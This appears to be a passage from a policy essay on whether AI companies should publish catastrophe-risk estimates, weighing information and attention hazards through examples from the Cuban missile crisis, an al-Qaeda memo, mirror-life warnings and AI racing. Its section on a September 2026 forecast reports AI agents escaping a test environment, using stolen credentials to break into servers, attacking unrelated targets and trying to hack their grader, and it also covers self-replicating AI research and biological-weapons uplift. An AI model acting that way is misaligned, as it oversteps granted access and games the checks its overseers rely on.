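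The rival's belief rises so much because a tripling is ten times as likely with a breakthrough as without one. The size of the new estimate matters only if it affects that ratio. An executive who has said 24% for years reveals almost nothing by repeating it on an ordinary day, while one who has always said 1% and suddenly says 3% may reveal a lot. A first estimate can also reveal something if listeners had a firm expectation of what it would be.

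Now suppose the company publishes the executive's estimate every January, and she revises it to reflect everything that happened during the year, including elections, new research and other companies' products. She might then triple it 30% of the time without any breakthrough. Of the 900 companies without a breakthrough, 270 would report a tripling, along with the same 50 that have one. The rival's belief would rise only to 50 in 320, or about 16%.

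The public would still learn what the executive believes, while the rival would have many more explanations to consider. But 30% is a generous assumption, since people might stop listening to someone whose estimate tripled nearly one year in three. If the figure were 15%, the rival's belief would rise to about 27%. The schedule also works only if the company keeps to it, because an unscheduled revision or a sudden refusal to give the January figure would attract attention. If the estimate has risen because of something urgent, the public may not be able to wait until January.

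The rival learns from the tripling only that something has probably happened, not what the company found or how it works. Even that can be an idea hazard. Suppose that trying to copy the breakthrough would cost him $1 billion and bring in $3 billion if there is one to copy. He should try if he thinks the chance that there is one is above one third. He would not try at 10% or 16%, but he would at 53%. A statement with no technical content could therefore start a race for a dangerous capability.

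The example assumes that the executive's alarm points to something worth copying. She might instead have become alarmed because a model resisted its operators in a test, which would give a competitor nothing to imitate and perhaps a reason to slow down. A safety breakthrough would lower her estimate, so a sudden fall could also leak information.

AI leaders have mostly given their estimates in response to obvious prompts. Amodei was answering an interviewer, and Hubinger was responding to a resignation that was already public. When everyone can see why a person is speaking, listeners can learn little from the timing about what happened inside the company that week.

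### Combining an estimate with other clues

A clue that is too weak to matter alone may matter to a rival who has others. US national security lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. In FindLaw's *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, the court recounted that the FBI's director wrote in 1982 about Operation Mosaic, an exercise that tested how a person could learn about the bureau's sources and investigations by combining harmless-looking records, released at different times, with one another or with what he already knew.

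The invented rival shows how this could happen with an estimate. Suppose he notices that the company has cancelled a product launch and that several of its researchers have stopped publishing. He considers each of these twice as likely if there has been a breakthrough. Together they raise his starting odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, to 4 to 9, or about 31%, just short of the one third at which he would invest. Now suppose the January estimate has also tripled. That is 1.67 times as likely with a breakthrough as without one (0.5 divided by 0.3), so the odds become 6.67 to 9, or about 43%, and he invests.

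So the mosaic argument can justify some concern even about an estimate published on a schedule. However, the calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If a lawsuit caused both the cancelled launch and the researchers' silence, the rival should give the pair much less weight. The calculation also addresses only whether there has been a breakthrough. A hundred such clues could make the rival almost certain that there has, but he would have no instructions unless one of the clues contained some. Combining clues therefore strengthens the leaking version of premise 2 but not the enabling version.

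The larger difficulty is that the argument applies to almost anything a company does, including its job advertisements and electricity contracts. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepted the theory as a statement of fact but said people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen traced the theory's history in freedom-of-information cases in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal. He thought the theory was essentially valid, but objected that the government had applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong and that invited abuse.

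An AI company could similarly claim that any remark about risk might give some unknown rival the last clue he needs. To be convincing, it would have to identify the other clues, at least roughly, and explain what the estimate would allow a rival to conclude that he could not conclude otherwise. It might not be able to do this in public, since that would draw attention to the clues, but it could explain privately to someone with the knowledge to check.

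### Kennedy's odds of war

Timing was especially important for one famous estimate by a head of government. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) reports that Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, quoted him as putting the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sorensen's book was published in 1965, three years after the crisis and after Kennedy's death.

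By then Kennedy's estimate could not help anyone to attack. It did not reveal where American forces had been, what they had planned to bomb or what Kennedy had known. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at "one in 100", and C. Douglas Dillon, who also sat on the committee advising the president, recalled that they hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. The men may have meant slightly different events, since Kennedy was speaking of war and Dillon of nuclear weapons. Hellman also warned that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Still, Kennedy's odds were at least thirty times Bundy's, although both men had followed the crisis from the centre of the same government.

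An estimate also cannot reveal facts that the person making it does not know. Hellman pointed out that the American participants in the Cuban missile crisis were unaware that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons, so no one could have learned either fact from Kennedy's estimate.

It would have been different if Kennedy had announced those odds on television at the height of the crisis. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have learned something about Kennedy, though nothing about American weapons. He could have concluded that Kennedy was very determined, since he was maintaining the blockade even though he thought war quite likely. Or he could have concluded that Kennedy expected Soviet forces to hit back if he attacked, and so would hesitate to bomb the missile sites. In that case, Khrushchev might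 have held out for better terms.

Bostrom discussed a related hazard, drawing on Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A country cannot easily make a believable threat to start a nuclear war, because doing so would be ruinous. It can more believably threaten to start something that might get out of hand, such as a conventional skirmish. The threat works only while both sides are unsure what would happen next, and Bostrom suggested that the superpowers may have kept their positions ambiguous for that reason. A president who stated his own odds of escalation would have removed some of that uncertainty.

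The Kennedys told Moscow how dangerous they thought the crisis was, though privately and without a number. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (Allison, 2012), in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that Robert Kennedy's preparatory notes stressed that the purpose of talking was "to emphasize danger". Dobrynin wrote that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) that Kennedy had said the Soviet government would undoubtedly respond somewhere in Europe if the Americans bombed the missile bases, and that millions of Americans and Russians would die in the war that followed.

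The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in a commentary available from the National Security Archive, found this admission remarkable. Somebody trying to make a threat believable should play down the chance of retaliation. Robert Kennedy did the opposite, which made an American attack look riskier and therefore less likely. They thought he was probably seeking a more cooperative way out of the crisis, and that it worked. Khrushchev accepted the American terms, but Robert Kennedy had also demanded an answer within a day and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so nobody can separate the effect of his warning from those of the deadline and the concession.

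The warning also changed as people passed it on. Ambassador Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had mentioned that some American generals were "itching for a fight". In Khrushchev's memoirs, which paraphrase Dobrynin's report from memory, this became a fear that the army might overthrow the president. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, later wrote that there had obviously never been any such threat. A number would have been harder to garble, but Khrushchev would still have had to guess what it implied about Kennedy's intentions.

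AI executives are seldom in Kennedy's position, because their rivals are not usually waiting to see whether they will give way. But if two companies were negotiating a joint pause in development, and the head of one announced that she put the odds of catastrophe at one in three, the other company might conclude that she would pause regardless, and so offer her less. That risk would give her a reason to keep the figure private until the talks ended, but not permanently.

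## Statements that fall between a method and an overall judgment

Much of what AI companies publish about danger falls between a method, which can help an attacker enormously, and a bare risk estimate such as "25%", which gives him nothing to act on. A company may announce that its model can troubleshoot laboratory work, or that it expects AI systems to start copying themselves across the internet next year. Neither announcement includes instructions, but an attacker would learn more from either one than from the estimate.

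To place such a statement, it helps to ask whether it narrows an attacker's search, whether the attacker could learn it anyway, and whether defenders or voters need it. The first two questions concern q1 − q0, the amount by which publication raises the chance of an attack, and the third the value of publishing.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible approaches, only one of which works, and tries them in random order. He will need about 500 attempts on average. A statement that rules out all but 100 approaches cuts this to about 50, and one that identifies the right approach cuts it to one. An overall probability of catastrophe rules out none of them, which leaves the average at about 500.

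### Eight kinds of statement

A method, such as the laboratory procedures in Fouchier's bird flu paper, is usually the most useful kind of statement to an attacker. A finding that a named system can do a named task is usually less useful. For example, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, named a model that could copy itself from machine to machine in Anthropic's simplified tests. A measured uplift is a measure of how much AI helps, without details of what it helps with. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gave one for biological weapons. The same essay includes a notice about a safety threshold, in which he explained that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because of such measurements.

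A scenario describes how events might unfold. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an AI takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water systems, transport and banks. A dated capability forecast gives a time when AI might be able to do something, and Amodei (2026) made one about the same sort of takeover in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A risk judgment can cover a single domain. For example, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) summarized Anthropic's view of the risk of harm from models acting largely on their own as "low, but not negligible". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is an overall probability.

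| Statement | Does it narrow an attacker's search? | Could he learn it anyway? | Who needs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes, often to a single approach | Sometimes, after long work | Defenders who can build a countermeasure from it |
| Named system, named task | Partly, by picking out a tool | Usually, if he can use the system | Defenders and regulators |
| Measured uplift | A little, by suggesting that the tool is worth using | Roughly, by trying it | Lawmakers and developers of similar models |
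| Threshold notice | A little, but it also warns him of new safeguards | Partly, by testing the model | Regulators and other developers |
| Scenario | Only if it names a weak point | Usually, since most draw on public events | People who run the systems at risk |
| Dated forecast | Hardly, though it suggests when to try | Roughly, from public trends | Defenders planning their work, and voters |
| Risk judgment for one domain | Hardly, since it names only a field | The field, yes | Voters and lawmakers setting priorities |
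| Overall probability | No | Not the speaker's own belief, but he has no use for it | Voters and lawmakers |

These answers describe typical cases, and a scenario can easily be more hazardous than an uplift figure. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), a security executive remarked that AI agents could cause damage around the world by breaking into a few widely used software providers. An attacker could learn where to look from that remark, but could also have worked it out from the faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024, which Ortutay recalled. If the executive had named one provider and a flaw in its software, the remark would have been close to a published method.

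One document may also contain several kinds of statement. The Anthropic risk assessment that called one risk "low, but not negligible" also reported that two named Claude models were more susceptible to misuse in certain computer-use settings, where they had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Someone planning a chemical attack could use that finding, if only to choose those settings, but the overall judgment would not help them.

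Defenders often want the same details as attackers, so making a method more useful to one side tends to make it more useful to the other. But a voter deciding whether to support a law on AI wants to know how bad things might get, how soon, and whether the people who know most are worried, and she can learn all this without seeing laboratory procedures.

### The biology passage in the January essay

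Amodei's January 2026 essay contains most of these kinds of statement within a few pages. He begins the passage on biological weapons by saying that biology is the area that worries him most, because an attack could be very destructive and is hard to defend against. He then declines to "go into detail about how to make biological weapons", for reasons he considers obvious.

In the next sentence he moves to what he calls a high level. He is concerned that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are approaching or may already have the knowledge needed to make and release such weapons from start to finish. This is a finding about what models can do, expressed as a concern. He refers to models in general and doesn't say which pathogen, step or product he has in mind.

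He adds that some pathogens could kill millions if somebody tried hard to spread them, which any reader who has lived through a pandemic could guess. He then says that this would still take great skill and specific steps that are not widely known. An attacker learns from this that he will meet hidden obstacles, but not what they are, and if anything the sentence should discourage him.

Amodei's next sentence is the most informative about how AI would help. He is concerned not only about fixed knowledge but also that a model might guide a person of average ability through a long process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. An attacker who had thought only of asking for a recipe might learn something from this, but not much, since anyone who has used a chatbot to repair something has had the same experience. The statement is also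 useful to defenders. In a note, Amodei explains that Anthropic's filters are meant to stop this sort of extended help, and that getting one isolated fact past them does not defeat their purpose.

Amodei also discusses mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such organisms might spread uncontrollably because nothing could digest them. This danger is an idea hazard, but prominent scientists had already publicized it in a letter and a report in 2024. Amodei adds that a much more capable AI might speed up the discovery of how to make these organisms, but does not indicate how.

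The uplift figure appears in his reply to sceptics. He writes that in 2023 they said models added nothing to what people could find on Google. He answers that genomes are freely available but that certain key steps and much practical know-how are not. The sceptics then objected that models could not help someone acquire a weapon. He replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

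An attacker could probably do little with that figure. In the earlier four-step example, where he had only a 1% chance at the hardest step, tripling would raise his overall chance from about 0.7% to about 2.2%. A model that made him certain to complete the three easy steps would raise it only to 1%, an increase of 37%. So if the figure refers to a complete attack of this kind, he could infer that models help with something hard. But he couldn't infer what, and if he were stuck on a hard step, he would presumably ask a model about it anyway.

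The figure may not refer to a complete attack, because Amodei does not say whether "success" means killing people or finishing a task in a test. If models tripled the chance of success in each of two independent steps of an attack, the chance of completing both would rise ninefold. He also does not give the starting chance, so readers cannot tell whether it tripled from one in a billion, which would hardly be a reason for new laws, or from one in a hundred, which certainly would.

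These omissions make the figure less useful to lawmakers, and only some of them make it safer. An attacker could learn his odds from the starting point, but not how to improve them. A breakdown by step would be much more dangerous. If Anthropic reported that a model raised a novice's chance of completing one named step from 5% to 50% but didn't help with the next, an attacker would know when to consult the model and when to recruit a specialist. The total is therefore acceptable to publish, but the table of results used to calculate it might well not be.

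That verdict depends partly on safeguards. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin that some malicious users had switched to open-source models after encountering Claude's safeguards. If a freely downloadable model gave the same uplift with no filter, a company that published the figure and named the model would be telling attackers which model to use.

Immediately after the figure, Amodei gives its consequence, the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 and several later models. He then says that a model without safeguards might soon help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, get through the whole process. Regulators can use this to judge how many people might become dangerous, but an individual attacker learns little from it because he already knows what degree he has.

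Amodei's sentence about DNA suppliers probably narrows an attacker's search more than the uplift figure does. Companies make genetic material to order, and Amodei points out that no federal rule requires them to screen orders for pathogens. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a notorious virus. An attacker could conclude that one obstacle is weaker than he supposed. However, the study was already available, Amodei names none of the suppliers, and lawmakers can hardly decide whether to require screening without knowing that voluntary screening has failed. The second and third questions therefore justify including the sentence, although the first does not.

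The passage ends with a judgment about the whole domain. Amodei would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people he sees "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties that could reach the millions. He gives no probability, and early in the essay he says that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with calling the risk serious, because how serious a risk is depends partly on how likely it is.

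In another note, Amodei says more directly that companies should not have to disclose technical details about the specific steps in weapons production that they are blocking, and that the transparency laws passed so far allow for this. He is willing to tell the public how much models help, whom they might help and how worried he is, but not where in the process the help matters.

### The September forecast

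On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

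Amodei's main evidence was a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. He said the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He argued that a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He also believed that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors.

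He added that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at his own company. Anthropic found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

These incidents are better evidence about how AI agents behave than about what they will be able to do in a year, and even the evidence about behaviour is disputed. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what their training had taught them and that the test environments had extremely lax security. Sabin noted that OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

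Amodei relied on the pace of progress to get from the July incident to a takeover of the internet. The paragraph containing the forecast gives no probability and no measurement that connects the two. It also doesn't specify which weaknesses the swarm would use, where it would find enough computing power, or what would count as taking over the internet. Saying that a swarm "could be capable" of something in a year leaves open whether one will exist, escape and try.

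Security experts noticed the gaps. One told Sabin that the internet's networks are so varied that a single takeover is hard to imagine, and that people should ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power that defenders might cut off or attackers would have to pay for. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel complained that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their work.

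The forecast is slightly more hazardous than a bare probability. It specifies a kind of attack and a period, roughly March to September 2027, so a group planning to cause chaos might start recruiting now or wait for better models. But the idea was already public, and Amodei's paragraph added mainly a date and his own authority. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues had described an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, which devised a separate attack for each machine on a test network. Clark (2026) had summarized that work for general readers in *Import AI 467* on 3 August. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had covered another study, along with experts' doubts that such large models could be moved unnoticed.

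It was also more useful than a bare probability such as "more than 10%", because network operators and device makers can prepare specifically for a botnet. Critics could also dispute the details. Lee raised a good objection about computing power, which he could not have raised against Hubinger's estimate because it included no account of how AI would kill anyone.

A month later, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman addressed that objection. They reported that small models could already complete many of the separate steps of copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices, though they made mistakes when putting the steps together. Stronger models managed the whole process in simplified tests, and small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman thought that such a replicator might take days to double in number. If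 it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one copy would become a million in about two months. That is slow for malware, but the devices' owners might still be unable to respond in time.

This claim is narrower than Amodei's, since a program that spreads slowly through cheap devices has not taken over the internet. It is also easier to check, because anyone who repeats the tests in January will know whether small models have caught up. But it gives attackers more guidance, because Zhou and Freeman named a type of device and the first model to succeed, which moved the claim from a forecast towards a method. They had a good reason to include these details, since sceptics had asked how any of this could happen. Each time a company answers that question more fully, the company becomes more believable but also helps attackers a little more.

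The additional detail did not settle the argument. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility but said nobody yet knew how likely it was. Technical findings cannot fully replace a judgment about likelihood, even for people who understand them.

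Amodei's competitors also responded to the September essay. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours, although Trent regarded existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. It is hard to say how much the forecast contributed, because a company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down until it does so, and because Coxon had resigned and Hubinger had given his estimate only days earlier.

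### A line or a gradient

Amodei's note about weapons production suggests a sharp line between specific technical steps and everything else. The bird flu board originally drew a similar line between the papers' methods and their general conclusions. Both lines are meant to separate statements that give an attacker something to act on from statements that don't.

Several examples fit this view badly. The finding about DNA suppliers and the name of a broken encryption algorithm contain no instructions, but both could save an attacker time. In the search example, a statement might save the attacker anywhere from no attempts to about 500. A cutoff at 100 attempts would treat a saving of 99 very differently from a saving of 101. The saving also depends on what the listener already knows and whether defenders have fixed the weakness.

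The hazard is therefore a matter of degree. A company still needs rules that its staff can apply without calculating how long an attacker would have to search, and a fixed line can be good policy even when the risk has no natural cutoff, as with speed limits. One workable rule would be to withhold specific steps, the location of unrepaired flaws and any breakdown showing where AI helps most. This rule would allow nearly all of Amodei's biology passage, though someone would have to consider the sentence about DNA suppliers individually.

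A company's right to keep a method secret does not extend to its overall risk estimate, even though no sharp boundary separates a method from a capability finding, a capability finding from a forecast, or a forecast from an estimate. The hazard falls too far along the way. Cold bathwater is safe, even though nobody can name the exact temperature at which water begins to scald. An overall probability rules out none of the attacker's 1,000 approaches, so it scores zero on this scale.

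A company that has published an uplift figure or a dated forecast has already given attackers more guidance than they would get from its chief executive's estimate of the overall probability of AI catastrophe. It would therefore be inconsistent for the company to withhold that estimate on the grounds that it would help attackers.

The company might have other grounds, because the ordering ranks statements only by how much they guide an attacker. A sudden change in an estimate can still reveal a secret. If somebody ranked the same eight kinds of statement by how much they would frighten the public, Hubinger's would probably come near the top, and a page of virology methods that few people could follow might come last.

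An overall risk estimate is worth publishing for what voters and lawmakers can learn from it; its harmlessness to attackers would not be reason enough. Narrower judgments don't always provide the same information. Suppose a company gives a 5% chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens, 5% from cyberattacks and 5% from AI systems that escape control. The chance of at least one could be as high as 15% if the three never happen together, or as low as 5% if they always do. Outsiders don't know how much the company thinks the three overlap, so they can't work out its overall estimate unless someone at the company tells them.

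## Whether warnings attract attackers and competitors

An overall probability of catastrophe doesn't rule out any of an attacker's approaches, but it might change the order in which he tries them. In the earlier example, he had 1,000 approaches to search and needed about 500 attempts on average. Suppose his intended victims keep saying in public that they fear 20 of these approaches, including the one that works. If he starts with those 20, he will need about ten attempts on average, even though nobody has told him anything he couldn't have found in a library.

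Bostrom called this an attention hazard, and he noted that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. But the shortcut saves the attacker little if he would have tried those 20 approaches first anyway, and it doesn't help him if he can't carry out the one that works.

### The al-Qaeda memo

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons, for all their extreme danger, only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept worrying aloud that people could make them "simply with easily available materials". René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating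 Terrorism Center at West Point.

The message became public because Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed they had come from the office of Atif, whom an American air strike had killed in November 2001. Letters to Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, were also found in an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp. They describe early work on an anthrax weapon, so evidence of the programme does not depend on the seller's claim.

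Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

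Both accounts may be partly right. Bin Laden had already called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, so the group probably wanted them before Zawahiri wrote his message. The warnings may then have turned its interest towards biological weapons. Zawahiri may also have exaggerated their influence, because telling Atif that the enemy feared a weapon was a good way to get him to fund it.

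The programme began in May 1999 with a budget from Atif of only $2,000 to $4,000. Rauf failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, complained about the lack of money, and lost Zawahiri's confidence in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree from a Californian university and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. A US commission nevertheless concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than American intelligence agencies first thought. The warnings may therefore have helped to start a dangerous programme, even though it never produced an attack.

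According to Zawahiri, al-Qaeda learned from its enemies that a particular class of weapon existed and that it was easy to make. The second claim was attractive to a small group but largely wrong. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, acquired only a vaccine strain of anthrax that does not cause disease. Cohen also vividly described what would happen if somebody used the weapon, without saying how likely that was. If he had announced a one in four chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack within ten years, without mentioning anthrax, Zawahiri would have learned only that American officials were worried about terrorism.

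So the memo is a better argument against some statements AI companies already make than against a bare estimate. Anyone who says AI could make it much easier to design a biological weapon is naming a class of weapon and saying it is getting easier to make, much as al-Qaeda's enemies did. Amodei's passage on biology comes closer to this than his 25% estimate does, although he also stressed how much skill an attacker would need.

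### The mirror-life warning

People who discover a new danger can also consider the attention hazard before they speak. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a form of the mirror life that Amodei later discussed in his essay. In an accompanying 300-page technical report, they judged it plausible, even likely, that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread through the environment without natural controls. They published this judgment with most of the evidence behind it.

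The report on mirror bacteria acknowledged that publication would draw attention to something destructive, and said that publishing was not the best way to deal with every threat. It gave two reasons for publishing in this case. The first was that well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria. Several had hoped to do so, with support from funders, and nobody could expect them to stop without knowing the danger.

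The second reason was that people who might want to cause harm would gain very little from the report in the near term. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would have required an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget, and a malicious group could not do this alone. Such a group might later benefit, however, from components that respectable laboratories had developed. Because the barriers would fall as the science advanced, it was better to discuss restrictions early. In terms of the earlier comparison, the scientists expected publication to make q1 lower than q0.

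They seem to have been right about their colleagues. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and helped write the paper, said in a November 2025 interview that several of his co-authors had once wanted to make mirror organisms. One of them, Kate Adamala, worked under a 2019 US government grant to create mirror cells and now argues against making them. About 100 scientists later signed a statement opposing their creation, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

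Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that, as of July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. The warning may also have attracted defenders. Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, on a possible way to detect such organisms.

This doesn't prove that the warning attracted nobody dangerous. A secret programme would not appear in a magazine, and experts still think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so a bad result has had little time to show. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could enable more groups to try to create mirror life. The evidence that the warning changed the minds of would-be builders is much stronger than any evidence about its effect on terrorists.

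Smith thought prevention was feasible partly because mirror life offers very little beyond scientific interest. An AI developer has far more to lose by stopping. In September 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic's upcoming share sale might value the company at $2 trillion. A warning that persuades people to give up an interesting project may not persuade a developer to give up that much money, and it might convince others to build the same thing.

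### Fear as a reason to build

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. According to the full text in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

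Altman had a motive for saying this because Yudkowsky had recently criticized him in public. Smoking Robot treated the post as a retort. But Altman did not invent the history. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Yudkowsky could have made that introduction without warning anyone about AI, though.

Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are better evidence about fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Fortune (2026) reported that they had spent weeks discussing their fears about who might end up controlling it. Musk, who was by then running another AI company, told the jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported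 that the judge called it "ironic" that he was working in the same field despite these risks.

Altman and Musk were opponents in the case, yet both have connected OpenAI's founding with worry about AI. Unless both were embellishing, alarm helped create one of the leading laboratories. People who want executives to speak freely should admit that this is a serious drawback of the warnings.

However, a person who thinks catastrophe is likely will found a safer laboratory only if he also believes that AGI is feasible, that somebody will build it anyway, and that it would be less dangerous in his hands. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% no matter who builds AGI has no safety reason to build it. Yudkowsky's early readers found the idea that AGI is feasible in his work at a time when few people believed it. An executive who gives a probability of catastrophe today isn't introducing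 anyone to that idea, since her company is openly trying to build AGI.

### Investors and governments

Critics have long accused AI companies of using warnings of catastrophe to sell their products. In June 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, the scientist Gary Marcus called their talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) also reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would sideline its competitors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that warnings of catastrophe also helped the industry in its dealings with governments.

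These are claims about motive, and a sincere warning could attract money just as easily. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) asked people in finance what they thought of September's warnings. An analyst at the ratings company S&P said that the question of whether a company might end civilization did not come up in his meetings. The article suggested that the danger is good for sales, because if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments must spend money on AI to defend themselves.

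The investor Paul Kedrosky, however, said some investors feared that the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute their holdings. Nobody in the article reported buying shares because of a probability of extinction. Investors who expect defensive spending to rise also need to know which attacks AI makes possible, and they would learn much more about that from a capability finding than from an estimate of "25%".

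The most worrying possibility is that a government hears that AI could destroy civilization and concludes that it must get the technology first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual motive for such a race, the belief that advanced AI will give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else. An executive's estimate of how likely AI is to go wrong is not a claim about how powerful it will be, but listeners may infer one from the other.

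Suppose an official thinks that racing would give his country an even chance of building superintelligence first, and that slowing down would give it none. He values being first at 100 units and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500. If he thinks racing would add 12 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, its expected gain is 50 units and its expected loss is 60, so he holds back. He then reads a warning and comes to believe that the added risk is 25 percentage points. He also concludes that anything so dangerous must be extremely powerful, and that being first is worth 300. The expected gain from racing is now 150 units and the expected loss is 125, so he races, even though he thinks it is about twice as dangerous as before.

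If the warning had changed only his estimate of the danger, he would have had even less reason to race. The harm in this invented case comes from his new belief about the prize, which he could get from many other statements. OpenAI has said that giving everyone a personal AI could be more transformative than electricity. If its chief executive refused to discuss catastrophe while the company kept making claims like that, a government would still hear about the prize but less about the risk.

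Real officials have said things that fit parts of this story. The week Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that the administration had already largely resisted binding AI regulation. His remarks are evidence that the warnings had not persuaded him to slow down, but not that they made him speed up.

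*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In that case, an estimate of that risk would do little good, but it would not have started the race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) offers some evidence on how much a stated risk matters to people who are already competing. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but also raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

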